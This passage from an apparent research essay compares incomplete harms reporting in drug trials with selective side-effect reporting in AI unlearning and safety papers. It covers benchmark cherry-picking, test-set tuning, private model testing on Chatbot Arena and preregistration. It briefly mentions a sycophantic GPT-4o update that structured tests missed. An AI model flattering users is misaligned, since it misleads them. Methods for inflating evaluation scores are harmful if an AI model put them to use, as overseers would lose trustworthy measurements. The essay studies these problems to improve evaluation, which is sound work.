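*Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* (Behroozian, Ripan and colleagues, 2024) found a median reporting quality of 33% across 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery. Eleven trials reported harms, 21 reported that there were none, and 26 didn't report whether any occurred. Readers of those 26 can't tell whether the surgeons saw no complications or didn't look for any. Even a report of no harms is weak evidence, because the average trial had only 69 patients. By the rule of three, zero complications in 69 patients is compatible with a true rate of up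 to about 4%.

The checklist also covers matters such as how investigators randomised patients, so the 33% doesn't measure harms reporting alone. Behroozian and colleagues also failed all 58 trials on explaining omitted outcomes, which seems unfair to any trial that had omitted nothing. Only three of the trials appeared after the 2022 update, so the audit can't show whether the update helped.

Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT averaged 38%, compared with 34% elsewhere, but the difference was not significant. With so few trials, this doesn't show that endorsement is useless. Hopewell and colleagues cite a much larger review of 16,604 trials, in which endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 CONSORT items. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove cause and effect, and such journals may be more careful in general. A journal can also endorse the guideline without enforcing it, as the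 *New England Journal of Medicine* told the COMPare team.

Poor reporting in trials carries over into the reviews that doctors rely on. Bie, Martiny and colleagues (2025), in *Physical harms in colorectal cancer screening*, started from a list of 17 types of physical harm that bowel cancer screening can cause, such as bleeding and perforation of the bowel. The median trial reported four of the 17, and the median systematic review reported three. Four types appeared in none of the 16 reviews. Some of the 17, such as disturbed sleep, matter much less than others, and many of the 24 trials began before CONSORT Harms existed. But seven of the 15 trials with a protocol also departed from it when reporting harms, although that count includes trials whose protocols were merely vague about harms.

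Checklists therefore seem to help somewhat, but they leave large gaps. The registry's 99% figure for serious adverse events suggests that a compulsory form works better, at least for harms that have a field on the form.

### Which of these problems do models share?

A benchmark works like a structured questionnaire: every model gets the same questions, and the results show only what those questions cover. User complaints and testers' remarks are more like the side effects patients report unprompted. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, testers expressed unease about it, but the structured tests did not reveal a problem. Developers need both sources but should count them separately, because a side effect will look rarer if they wait for complaints than if they test for it.

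Labels cause a similar problem. If a judge model sorts replies to dangerous requests into "harmful" and "harmless", it will usually count a string of meaningless characters as harmless, so a broken model may seem to have become safer. Saved model outputs are the equivalent of case report forms, because other researchers can read and reclassify them, which they can't do with a table of scores.

An AI safety paper that mentions only the benchmarks with a significant drop, or with a drop of more than 2 points, applies nearly the same filters that removed adverse events from journal articles. RMU's virology score collapsed but its MMLU total barely moved, so either filter would have hidden the collapse if the paper had reported only the total.

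Some of medicine's difficulties mostly disappear in tests of AI models, however. A developer can put an identical question to the altered and unaltered models, whereas a patient can't take both the drug and the placebo at once. Models also don't drop out or switch groups, as the adolescents on placebo did. If someone suspects a new side effect years later, researchers can test a stored copy of the model for it, but the investigators in Study 329 could not go back and ask their patients again. Because researchers can repeat these tests as often as they like, rarity is a weaker excuse for missing a side effect in a model than in a drug trial.

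This advantage depends on access to the model. Qi and colleagues could discover TAR's garbled output because Tamirisa and colleagues had released the altered models. When a developer keeps a model private or withdraws it, outsiders have only the published results, much like readers of a drug trial.

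## Do AI safety papers select the side-effect results they report?

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety papers select the side-effect results they report. Unlike the Danish trials, papers on unlearning and safety training rarely have a protocol on file, so there is usually nothing to compare the published results with. The rates found in medicine can't be applied to AI safety, because the two fields have different rules and habits.

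*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closest to estimating how often AI safety papers report results selectively. In its pilot study of ten alignment papers, one met the standard for complete reporting (95% interval: 1.8% to 40.4%). None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim, but nine discussed their limitations in some detail.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers against a stricter code, and all eight got zero for full reporting. To get the top score, a paper had to report failures and null results alongside successes and specify its primary outcomes in advance. Doubtful cases got the lower score, so a paper could get zero even if nothing was hidden. Navaie chose the eight papers as illustrations and coded the pilot alone, and doesn't present either set of results as a finding about the whole field. A preregistered study of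 at least 30 papers, now under way, should give a better estimate of how complete reporting is, but it won't show whether the results influenced what authors left out.

Audits in other parts of machine learning also show only which outcomes are missing. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) examined papers on methods for choosing which experiment to run next. Only 20% reported both the final result and the performance along the way, although the winning method can depend on which measure is used. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of work on making AI systems more efficient, assesses selective reporting by counting how many reports cover quality, efficiency, both or neither. A similar count for safety papers would be useful but would have the same limitation.

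### Inherited tests

Many shared blind spots arise innocently, because researchers use the tests other researchers already use. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used the forget-and-retain format. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%, and almost half the papers used one of the five most popular benchmarks. The papers that used those five received more than 80% of the citations in the set, so a newcomer would mostly read work that relied on them. The 72 papers came from a public reading list, which may not represent the field.

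The habit continues in at least some recent work. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) tests its method on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and follows OpenUnlearning's choice of retain texts for WMDP. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) uses TOFU and MUSE with OpenUnlearning's protocol.

Using a conventional benchmark gives some protection against selection. A researcher who uses TOFU because everyone else does hasn't chosen it based on their own results. But those who rely on TOFU all miss the side effects it doesn't measure, and 20 papers that report good retention on it provide much less evidence than 20 papers that use different tests. The WMDP paper warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

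Convention also leaves authors with many choices. TOFU has three sizes of forget set, MUSE has two bodies of text, and researchers can run both on several models. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that studies differ in the evidence they use to claim success.

The choice of metrics can even reverse a ranking. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, first with a score that combined forgetting, utility and privacy, and then without privacy. The privacy part measures how closely a model resembles one retrained without the forget set when somebody tests whether particular text was in its training data. These are three of the eight methods, with scores from 0 to 1:

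| Method | With privacy | Rank | Without privacy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 1 | 0.49 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 2 | 0.53 | 5 |
| GradDiff | 0.009 | 8 | 0.87 | 1 |

GradDiff removes information so aggressively that the resulting model no longer resembles one retrained without the targeted data, which ruins its privacy score. Dorna and colleagues published rankings both with and without privacy. Someone promoting a variant of GradDiff could leave privacy out, and few readers would be suspicious, because privacy scores require a retrained model that developers usually don't have.

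### The best three of ten

Suppose that an intervention lowers the true score on each of ten benchmarks by 2 points, and that each measured drop has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the researchers report only the three benchmarks with the smallest measured drops, the expected average is

reported drop = true drop − *c* × error = 2 − 1.07 × 1.5 ≈ 0.4 points

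Here *c* is the average of the three largest of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution. It depends on how many benchmarks the researchers ran and how many they report:

| Benchmarks reported | Expected average drop |
|---|---|
| All ten | 2.0 |
| Best five | 0.9 |
| Best three | 0.4 |
| Best one | −0.3 (an apparent gain) |

Every number in such a table would be a genuine measurement. A reader who assumed the researchers had chosen the three benchmarks in advance would calculate a margin of error of ±1.7 points and conclude there was no significant drop.

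Errors on real benchmarks are probably correlated, since one unlucky training run can lower several scores at once. This weakens the effect. With a correlation of 0.5, the average drop on the best three would be about 0.9 points.

Uneven damage makes selection much more misleading. If three of the ten benchmarks truly fell by 7 points and the other seven didn't change, the average loss would still be about 2 points. But the three best results would almost always come from the seven undamaged benchmarks and show an average gain of about 1.2 points. TAR's losses were similarly uneven, with a moderate fall on MMLU and a collapse on school mathematics.

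*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates the problem using a collection of real datasets for testing programs that classify time series, such as heartbeat recordings. The paper reports results on only 20 datasets, chosen so that a deliberately worthless idea beats the standard method on all of them. It notes that many papers report results on only some of the archive's datasets without explaining the choice, and that outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose them before seeing any results.

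Computer security offers a closer parallel to safety interventions, since defences against attacks often slow the computer down. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018) surveyed papers on such defences. Some gave no figures for the slowdown, and others left out parts of a standard benchmark suite. *Benchmarking Crimes* concludes from the parts that authors often omitted that the published figures very likely understated the slowdown. It doesn't establish why authors omitted them.

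### Tuning on the score that gets reported

A paper that reports every benchmark can still contain selected results. If researchers choose λ or a training checkpoint by its retention score and then report that same score, they have partly selected for luck. This biases the result in the same way as reporting only the best three benchmarks.

Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, and for most methods the tuned settings included the weight on the retain loss. They picked the version of each method with the best combination of forgetting and utility, then counted both measures towards the final ranking. They argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate because the method has to remove that exact material. This is convincing, but it doesn't extend to the retention questions, which are only a sample of everything the model should keep. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that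 the field has no standard for which metrics to use in selection and which to save for the final evaluation.

How large is the bias? Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks to find out. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings. They then compared the version that did best on the test set with the version that did best on a separate validation set. The difference between their test scores is the inflation. These are the averages over the eight types of model tested on each benchmark:

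| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digit recognition) | 4,000 | 1.1 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.3 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (image recognition) | 60,000 | 0.1 |

The inflation was generally larger with less data, as expected if it comes mostly from luck. Evaluation retain sets are often smaller than any of these. According to *Forget What Comes Next*, TOFU measures utility with 400 questions about retained authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about the world, and MUSE uses 100 questions about retained texts.

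Fregonara and colleagues describe their results as fairly reassuring. In 35 of 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When they tuned every model on the test set, the rankings stayed the same on three benchmarks, and only one pair of nearly equal models swapped places on each of the other two. A comparison between unlearning methods should therefore be reasonably reliable if every method gets the same number of trials.

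A claim that nothing else changed, though, compares an altered model picked from many versions with a single unaltered model that nobody selected. When Fregonara and colleagues gave only one model the advantage of test-set tuning, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. Inflation of 1 or 2 points is also about as large as the losses that unlearning papers treat as negligible. It always favours the altered model, so it doesn't average out over many papers as random error does.

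The inflation may be larger or smaller for unlearning, since these experiments used classifiers and ordinary training. Random search is also a weak way to exploit a test set, so a researcher who adjusts λ by hand after seeing each score could end up with a larger bias.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective disclosure in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking in which users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data covering 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the operators let a few developers test many versions privately, publish the score of the one they preferred and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

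The operators allowed this, so it wasn't necessarily misconduct by the developers. The number of versions doesn't show how much any published score gained, so Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by running simulations and entering private versions of their own. They concluded that choosing the best version raises scores. They recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every score and cap the number of private versions, for example at three per developer.

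Some developers could also learn much more about the test than others. By the study's estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on test data in this way is much like training on the evaluation retain set.

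Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that users saw one of their models less often than its commercial rivals. They disclose this, and the finding about private versions doesn't depend on how they judge anyone's motives. But the study concerns companies competing for publicity, and it didn't look at side effects. It shows that AI developers will test many versions in private when the rules allow it. This makes similar selection in safety papers more plausible, but doesn't show how common it is.

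*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, September 2026) addresses cases where the number of private attempts is unknown. It calculates how many hidden attempts a developer could have made before a published lead stops being convincing. The answer depends on how similar the attempts are, because 27 identical models give a developer only one chance at a lucky score. In the paper's main illustration, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. To be convincing, a lead must then be about 2.3 to 2.8 times its standard error, compared with 1.6 times for a single attempt.

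Model versions that look nearly identical can still give a researcher several chances at a good score. Yang and Chen examined five variants of a small Qwen model whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.90, but when they simulated new samples of questions, the variants' overall scores correlated at only 0.46. The overall score weights MMLU (about 14,000 questions) and GSM8K (1,319) equally, so most of the random variation comes from GSM8K. When the researchers resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Models trained with different values of λ are also closely related, so a search over 27 values probably gives far fewer than 27 independent chances. But the calculation assumes a fixed set of candidates and doesn't cover a researcher who keeps adjusting a model in response to its scores.

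On a different leaderboard, they also checked 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had made only one attempt. One of the other three would lose its support if the developer had privately tried three or more versions. Hidden selection therefore mattered much less on this leaderboard than ordinary noise. Many small differences in retention scores may likewise mean little, even if nobody selected the results.

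### Incentives

Researchers who propose a safety intervention have a reason to want their tests to show few side effects. A method that removes dangerous knowledge but damages the rest of the model is hard to promote, and reviewers will probably ask about any loss of utility. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a bias towards publishing positive results in machine learning and argues that the search for a positive result encourages questionable research practices.

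The favorable result in a side-effect test is usually that nothing changed, and a small or insensitive test can produce that result even when researchers report every score. Missed side effects may therefore be much more common than suppressed results, even among researchers who badly want to report no side effects.

Some papers have also reported unwelcome results in full. Li and colleagues reported RMU's virology scores, and Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's drop in MMLU score. Li and colleagues left the virology result out of their abstract, which could be selective emphasis or the usual habit of summarising the overall score.

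Competition gives researchers who propose a new method a reason to look for damage that older methods caused, as Ling and colleagues did when they tested RMU with mixed prompts. But competitors choose their tests too, and a test that the old method fails and the new one passes makes a good paper. Published criticism of a method may therefore exaggerate its side effects, just as the original paper may understate them.

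### What outsiders can check

When a model's weights are public, researchers can test it years later for side effects that the original study didn't measure. This isn't possible in a medical trial, because nobody can go back and measure a side effect in the same patients under the same conditions. Qi and colleagues found TAR's failures in mathematics and writing by running new tests on a released model. Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 models, including the unlearned versions from their comparison, so other researchers can check them for damage that the original tests missed.

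Outside testing is common for safety benchmarks, at least for widely used models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 101,955 published results on 5,816 models. The rate of reporting by the developer alone was 0.8% for safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 15.1% for tests of AI agents. But nearly all the results lacked the information needed to rerun the test, and developers' own reports were the worst. An outsider who gets a lower score may be unable to tell whether the developer picked a favourable result or used a different prompt.

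Many papers also leave out the error estimates that readers need to judge a small change. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited 227 papers that compared AI systems by having a language model judge their answers. Of the papers to which each check applied, about 46% reported the uncertainty in their results and 20% reported replication. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with human checks about 88% of the time.

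Outsiders can retest only the versions that researchers chose to release, and a search over λ may have produced dozens of others. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions because those versions had answered users on a public website. In most safety research, only the authors have logs of the other versions and tests they tried.

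## Would preregistration and registered reports help?

If researchers published their planned tests before running them, outsiders could compare the plan with the paper. But COMPare's experience with drug trials suggests that publishing a plan does little to prevent selective reporting unless someone enforces it. With registered reports, reviewers check the paper against the plan before publication.

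### The two stages of a registered report

*Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how registered reports work. At stage 1, researchers send a journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for a better design. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal commits to publishing the final paper whatever the results. At stage 2, the researchers add the results and a discussion. They can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval. They can add unplanned analyses but can't base the main conclusions on them.

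Preregistration alone is much looser than a registered report. Researchers upload a plan to an online repository, where nobody reviews its quality. They can depart from the plan later, and few if any journals require editors or reviewers to compare it with the paper. Authors can also keep a plan private, for up to four years on one popular repository and indefinitely on another, so a researcher could register several plans and reveal only the one that worked.

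With a registered report, the journal also can't reject a paper for finding that an unlearning method ruined the model's reasoning, so researchers have less reason to look for a test that hides the damage.

Many journals also demand large samples. *Cortex*, the neuropsychology journal that launched the format in 2013, requires a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect at a significance level of 0.02. A side-effect test with a 2-point margin and 14% of answers flipping would need about 3,900 questions to meet that standard, compared with the 2,164 Singh calculated for looser requirements.

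### Do registered studies report fewer positive results?

If registration prevents selective reporting, registered studies should have fewer positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of ordinary papers. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large US government-funded heart trials published before 2000 with later ones, all of which had registered their outcomes before publication. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) studied an early version of the format at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which between 1976 and 1993 accepted some papers before data collection. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched preregistered psychology studies with unregistered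 ones on similar topics, leaving out registered reports.

| What was counted as positive | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology: support for a paper's first hypothesis | 44% of 71 registered reports | 96% of 152 papers |
| Heart trials: benefit on the primary outcome | 8% of 25 trials | 57% of 30 trials |
| Parapsychology: significant tests | 8.4% of 131 tests | 28.4% of 232 tests |
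| Psychology, preregistration only: average share of positive results | 69% in 193 studies | 68% in 193 studies |

Three of these gaps are very large, but nobody assigned studies to a format at random. Authors may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would produce fewer positive results even if the format did nothing to reduce bias. *Registered Reports* introduced an early special issue of a psychology journal whose 15 articles all repeated earlier studies, and researchers often repeat a study because they are unsure of its result. The format also attracts different kinds of research. Binney and colleagues found that only one of 62 registered reports in *Cortex* involved people with neuropsychological conditions, compared with nearly half of the ordinary articles.

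This objection applies less to the parapsychology comparison. If psychic abilities don't exist, all the hypotheses are equally false, and about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The rate for registered reports is compatible with that (95% interval: 4.0% to 16.8%), but the rate for the other papers is more than five times the 5% expected by chance. The choice of hypothesis can't explain this excess. Selective analysis may explain it, but the registered experiments may also have been better designed. The journal apparently didn't keep the original plans, so nobody can check whether the authors followed them.

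Kaplan and Irvin report that 12 of the 25 later heart trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end of each trial, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

But registration can't have worked quite as the comparison suggests, because 18 of the 25 trials were first funded before the registry opened in 2000, so many probably registered after they had started. Standard heart care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show, and the funding agency had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't establish cause.

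The earlier trials' greater use of surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, doesn't explain the fall, even though these are easier to improve than survival. Judging by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about half of the earlier trials measured clinical events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks. Seven of those 14 trials showed a benefit, compared with one of 21 later trials.

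The last row of the table gives little reason to expect much from preregistration alone. Registered reports may owe most of their effect to review before the results are known, or to the guarantee of publication. But the finding of no difference is imprecise. The 99% interval for the rate in preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%, so a reduction of 13 points is still possible. Van den Akker and colleagues also counted results differently in the two groups, using preregistered hypotheses in one and nearly all reported tests in the other.

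They did find that preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, and that their sample sizes were more often calculated in advance. This may be because researchers who preregister are more careful. If planning does lead to larger samples, side-effect tests would benefit too.

*NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) proposes a randomised trial, which could separate the effect of the registered report format from the choices of the people who use it.

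If registered reports reduced bias in AI safety, where authors hope to find no side effects, more papers would report damage.

### The machine-learning workshops

Machine-learning researchers have tried the format on a small scale. After a 2019 trial in computer vision, organisers held a workshop in December 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, they complained that the field rewards researchers for beating the best existing score, so negative results often go unpublished and other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. The organisers published the workshop's papers in July 2021 (PMLR, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*).

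The organizers held a second pre-registration workshop in 2021 with a full review cycle, and NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* mentions several requests to repeat the event. Reviewers had to judge the argument and the experimental design because there were no scores to compare.

Preregistration didn't spread to the main conferences. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe the preregistration workshops as small initiatives with few submissions, and note that AI venues don't require preregistration. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) tested a short template with machine-learning researchers. It is cautiously optimistic about preregistration but calls it "no silver bullet".

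### Are plans pointless when experiments are cheap?

The most detailed recent case for preregistration in AI concerns behavioural experiments, in which researchers treat language models much like human participants. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) showed how much freedom these researchers have by testing for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, questions and analysis rules to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than people typically do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse, so a researcher could have chosen a version to support almost any conclusion.

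Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the primary outcome and how they will handle refusals. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A plan can have several stages if it states the rule for moving between them, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot model gets more than 90% right.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily search for a version that works. This is a reply to the objection that there is little point in registering such experiments. Vaccaro is right about the danger, but preregistration is also less effective for these experiments. A researcher can run one in the evening, register it the next morning and run it again. A drug company couldn't secretly do this with a heart trial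 involving thousands of patients.

Vaccaro compares this to systematic reviews, which use existing studies and are also easy to redo. Registries for these reviews are still widely endorsed, but that doesn't show that they prevent bias.

To counter such gaming, researchers using the template must disclose their pilot work and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. The risk is small if researchers did all their early runs on a private computer. Disclosure is more useful for honest researchers and their readers. If unlearning researchers reported that they had tried 27 values of λ, readers could use Yang and Chen's method to estimate how much of a good score might be luck.

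Critics also worry that preregistered plans discourage exploration, since many important findings about models came as surprises. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. This is convincing for claimed benefits, since a lucky finding should be tested again before it is accepted.

Registered reports work less well for assessing damage. Suppose a model passes its registered MMLU test and then, in an unplanned check, writes gibberish. Under the usual rules for registered reports, the main conclusion would rest on MMLU, and the gibberish would go under exploratory results. A journal that used the format for safety interventions would need an exception that lets unplanned evidence of serious damage change the main conclusion.

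Another objection is that AI researchers already share their code, so anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that shared code reproduces only the final version, not the others the researchers tried. That is true of a dropped benchmark, but for a side effect that nobody tested, a public model is more useful than a preregistered plan, as it was with TAR.

### Sixty training runs and a broken embargo

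Research plans often have to change once work starts. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, repeated laboratory experiments as registered reports, and 67% of the protocols that reviewers had approved needed changes once the experiments began. A study of models should be more predictable, since researchers can write most of the plan as code. Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, wrote the plan this way and still deviated from part of it.

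The study, which wasn't about safety, tested whether a system of four linked language-model modules learns to combine arithmetic steps better when each module can read only its own instruction. Marincat trained sixty systems, twelve in each of five conditions. Before generating the test problems, Marincat published the code and decision rules, with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change to the files.

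The main comparison could succeed only if the restricted systems beat the unrestricted ones by at least 20 percentage points in at least 11 of 12 matched pairs, on both two-step and three-step problems. All 12 pairs passed, with a median advantage of about 85 points.

The plan also included an embargo. Marincat would run the final tests only after all sixty systems had finished training, which would have prevented early results from influencing the remaining work. But the software tested each system as soon as its training ended, so 59 of the 60 results existed before the last run finished. Marincat then saw summaries of the results before correcting a mistake in the plan's paperwork, which listed 1,224 questions for a secondary test instead of 2,448.

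Because the paper discloses all this, readers can work out what the early results could have changed. Marincat had already fixed the number of systems and the thresholds, and the smallest advantage in any pair was 39 points, nearly twice the required margin. The corrected number followed from code that was already public, and it didn't affect any scores. The broken embargo therefore probably didn't produce the main result.

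Early results could still have influenced which failed runs Marincat repeated. The paper reports repeating only runs with logged technical failures, but readers have to rely on Marincat's own records for this. Some other records are missing, including the results of checks on the rented computers. Disclosure can't restore the protection the embargo was meant to give, but outsiders can retest the final models, which are public.

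The fixed thresholds also limited what Marincat could claim. In an earlier study, the median accuracy on three-step problems was 69.88%, below the required 70%, and the new paper still counts that study as a formal failure. It also reports that a check on whether the systems used certain labels failed in all twelve cases, and that two planned comparisons were inconclusive. Without a public plan, it would have been easy to round 69.88% up to 70% and omit the other results.

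The final verdict came less than two days after the plan was archived. A less scrupulous researcher could have run the whole study privately the week before, and the time stamps would have looked the same. Marincat drew the random seed for the test problems after publishing the plan, which helps if readers trust that there was no earlier draw. Basing the seed on a public lottery held after the plan was published would have removed the need for that trust.

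### Side effects that nobody predicted

A researcher can follow a preregistered plan exactly and still miss severe damage. Suppose Li and colleagues had registered the MMLU total as their only side-effect outcome, with a margin of 2 points. RMU would probably have passed despite the collapse in the virology score, and they would have had no deviation to declare.

Stage 1 review gives a registered report some advantage here. A reviewer might have asked for virology scores, or for a test that required the model to write, while the authors could still add one. But reviewers mostly know the same benchmarks as authors. They probably would not have suggested asking a model that had forgotten the Challenger disaster which letter appears twice in "Challenger".

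Pilot runs cause a different problem. Researchers normally tune an unlearning method by watching its retention scores, so by the time they have a method worth registering, they know which benchmarks it damages. Take the earlier example of ten benchmarks, each with a random error of 1.5 points. Suppose that the researchers register the three that looked best in a pilot, then train a new model and test it on new questions, so that the random errors are fresh. The expected results are:

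| True damage | Best three reported from a single run | Best three from a pilot, registered and run again |
|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks fall by 2 points | 0.4-point drop | 2.0-point drop |
| Three fall by 7 points and seven don't change | 1.2-point gain | No change |

Registration keeps lucky scores from biasing the result, which solves the problem when the intervention damages every benchmark equally. When the damage is uneven, the registered result is accurate for the three chosen benchmarks and would replicate, but it omits an average loss of 2.1 points across all ten. To see that loss, readers would need the pilot scores on every benchmark, not just the number of pilot runs.

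Existing rules on prior knowledge don't account well for what authors learn from earlier, similar training runs. Binney and colleagues describe a six-level scale that one review platform uses to rate how much authors knew before their plan was accepted. Level 6, the best, requires that none of the data exist yet. A new training run would qualify even if the authors already knew what to expect from twenty nearly identical runs.

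Preregistration can protect a claim such as "this method lowers scores by less than 2 points on these five tests". It can fix the tests, the margin, the prompt format and the rule for choosing λ in advance, so that researchers can't quietly change any of them to suit the results. But it can't show that the five tests were the right ones or were sensitive enough to detect damage.

No plan can list every outcome covered by a claim that everything else stayed the same. But researchers can register how they will search for unexpected side effects, including who will examine the model, for how long and with what kinds of prompts, and promise to report everything they find. The 2022 CONSORT extension contains a similar recommendation for trial investigators. Such a search would support the narrower claim that a stated amount of searching found only the reported problems.

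## How should a side-effect evaluation be designed and reported?

Preregistration can commit researchers to a plan, but it doesn't determine which tests the plan should include. Medical researchers have mainly addressed this problem by agreeing on a minimum list of outcomes to measure for each disease.

### A minimum set of tests

A *core outcome set* lists the outcomes that every trial of a given condition should measure and report, though investigators can add others. *The core outcome measures in effectiveness trials (COMET) initiative* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2015) describes the main organisation behind these sets, which started in 2010 and tries to involve patients in choosing outcomes. The set for rheumatoid arthritis has seven outcomes, plus an eighth for trials that last a year or more. If a trial leaves one out, readers can notice without seeing its protocol.

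Many trials don't use core outcome sets. In *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021) looked for studies of how often trials used each of 337 sets, and found such studies for only 17. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Only 3% of trials used a spinal cord injury set that has a single outcome, so a short list doesn't guarantee use. When one study asked investigators why they hadn't measured the full set, most hadn't known about it when they designed their trial.

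In a study of opioid trials for chronic pain, 99% measured pain but only 7% measured how well patients got on with other people. Unlearning papers have a similar imbalance when they test the forget set thoroughly and everything else briefly.

Pressure from regulators may explain the success in rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation*, use of that set increased after the American and European drug regulators endorsed it in 1996 and 1998. The timing doesn't prove the endorsements caused the increase, but ClinicalTrials.gov's compulsory form also produced much more complete reporting than voluntary guidelines did.

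Unlearning researchers already share tests such as TOFU and WMDP, but mostly out of habit. To define a core set of side-effect tests, they would need to agree on which abilities matter, preferably with the people who need those abilities, such as virologists. They could then require every paper to report effects on knowledge close to the target, written output, over-refusal and compliance with other harmful requests.

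The main objection to a fixed, public test set is that developers can train their models on its questions, whereas a drug company can't train a pill on a pain questionnaire. In the Challenger experiment, NPO's gains on the questions used in training did not carry over to new ones. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that the private testing of many model versions seen on Chatbot Arena might spread to safety tests.

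Evaluators could publish the list of abilities but keep some of the questions secret. A third party, such as a government institute, could hold the secret questions and replace some of them each year. Changing the questions normally makes scores from different years hard to compare, but that matters less for side effects, because evaluators can give the current questions to both the altered and unaltered models.

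Even with secret questions, a developer who can submit many versions can publish only the luckiest score, so the third party would have to limit attempts or publish every result. If it sends the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes. A set with both public and secret questions would be a reasonable compromise, and a model that did much better on the public ones would arouse suspicion.

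### Predicting where the damage will be

A shared evaluation set can't include questions close to every possible target. Questions about space shuttles are useful for testing a model that has to forget the Challenger disaster, but not one that has to forget virology. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict which knowledge an unlearning run would damage before it started.

They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then made two models unlearn each of the 100 sets separately, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. They measured damage on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about other topics. For each passage, they divided the model's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before.

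With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The average damage followed the same order for every model and method, though NPO and UNDIAL had much smaller effects. When Su and colleagues gave the Llama model multiple-choice questions after gradient ascent, its accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. In that test, accuracy on other topics fell almost as much as accuracy on the same topic.

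The quantity they tried to predict was

damage ratio = log(perplexity increase on the test set) ÷ log(perplexity increase on the forget set)

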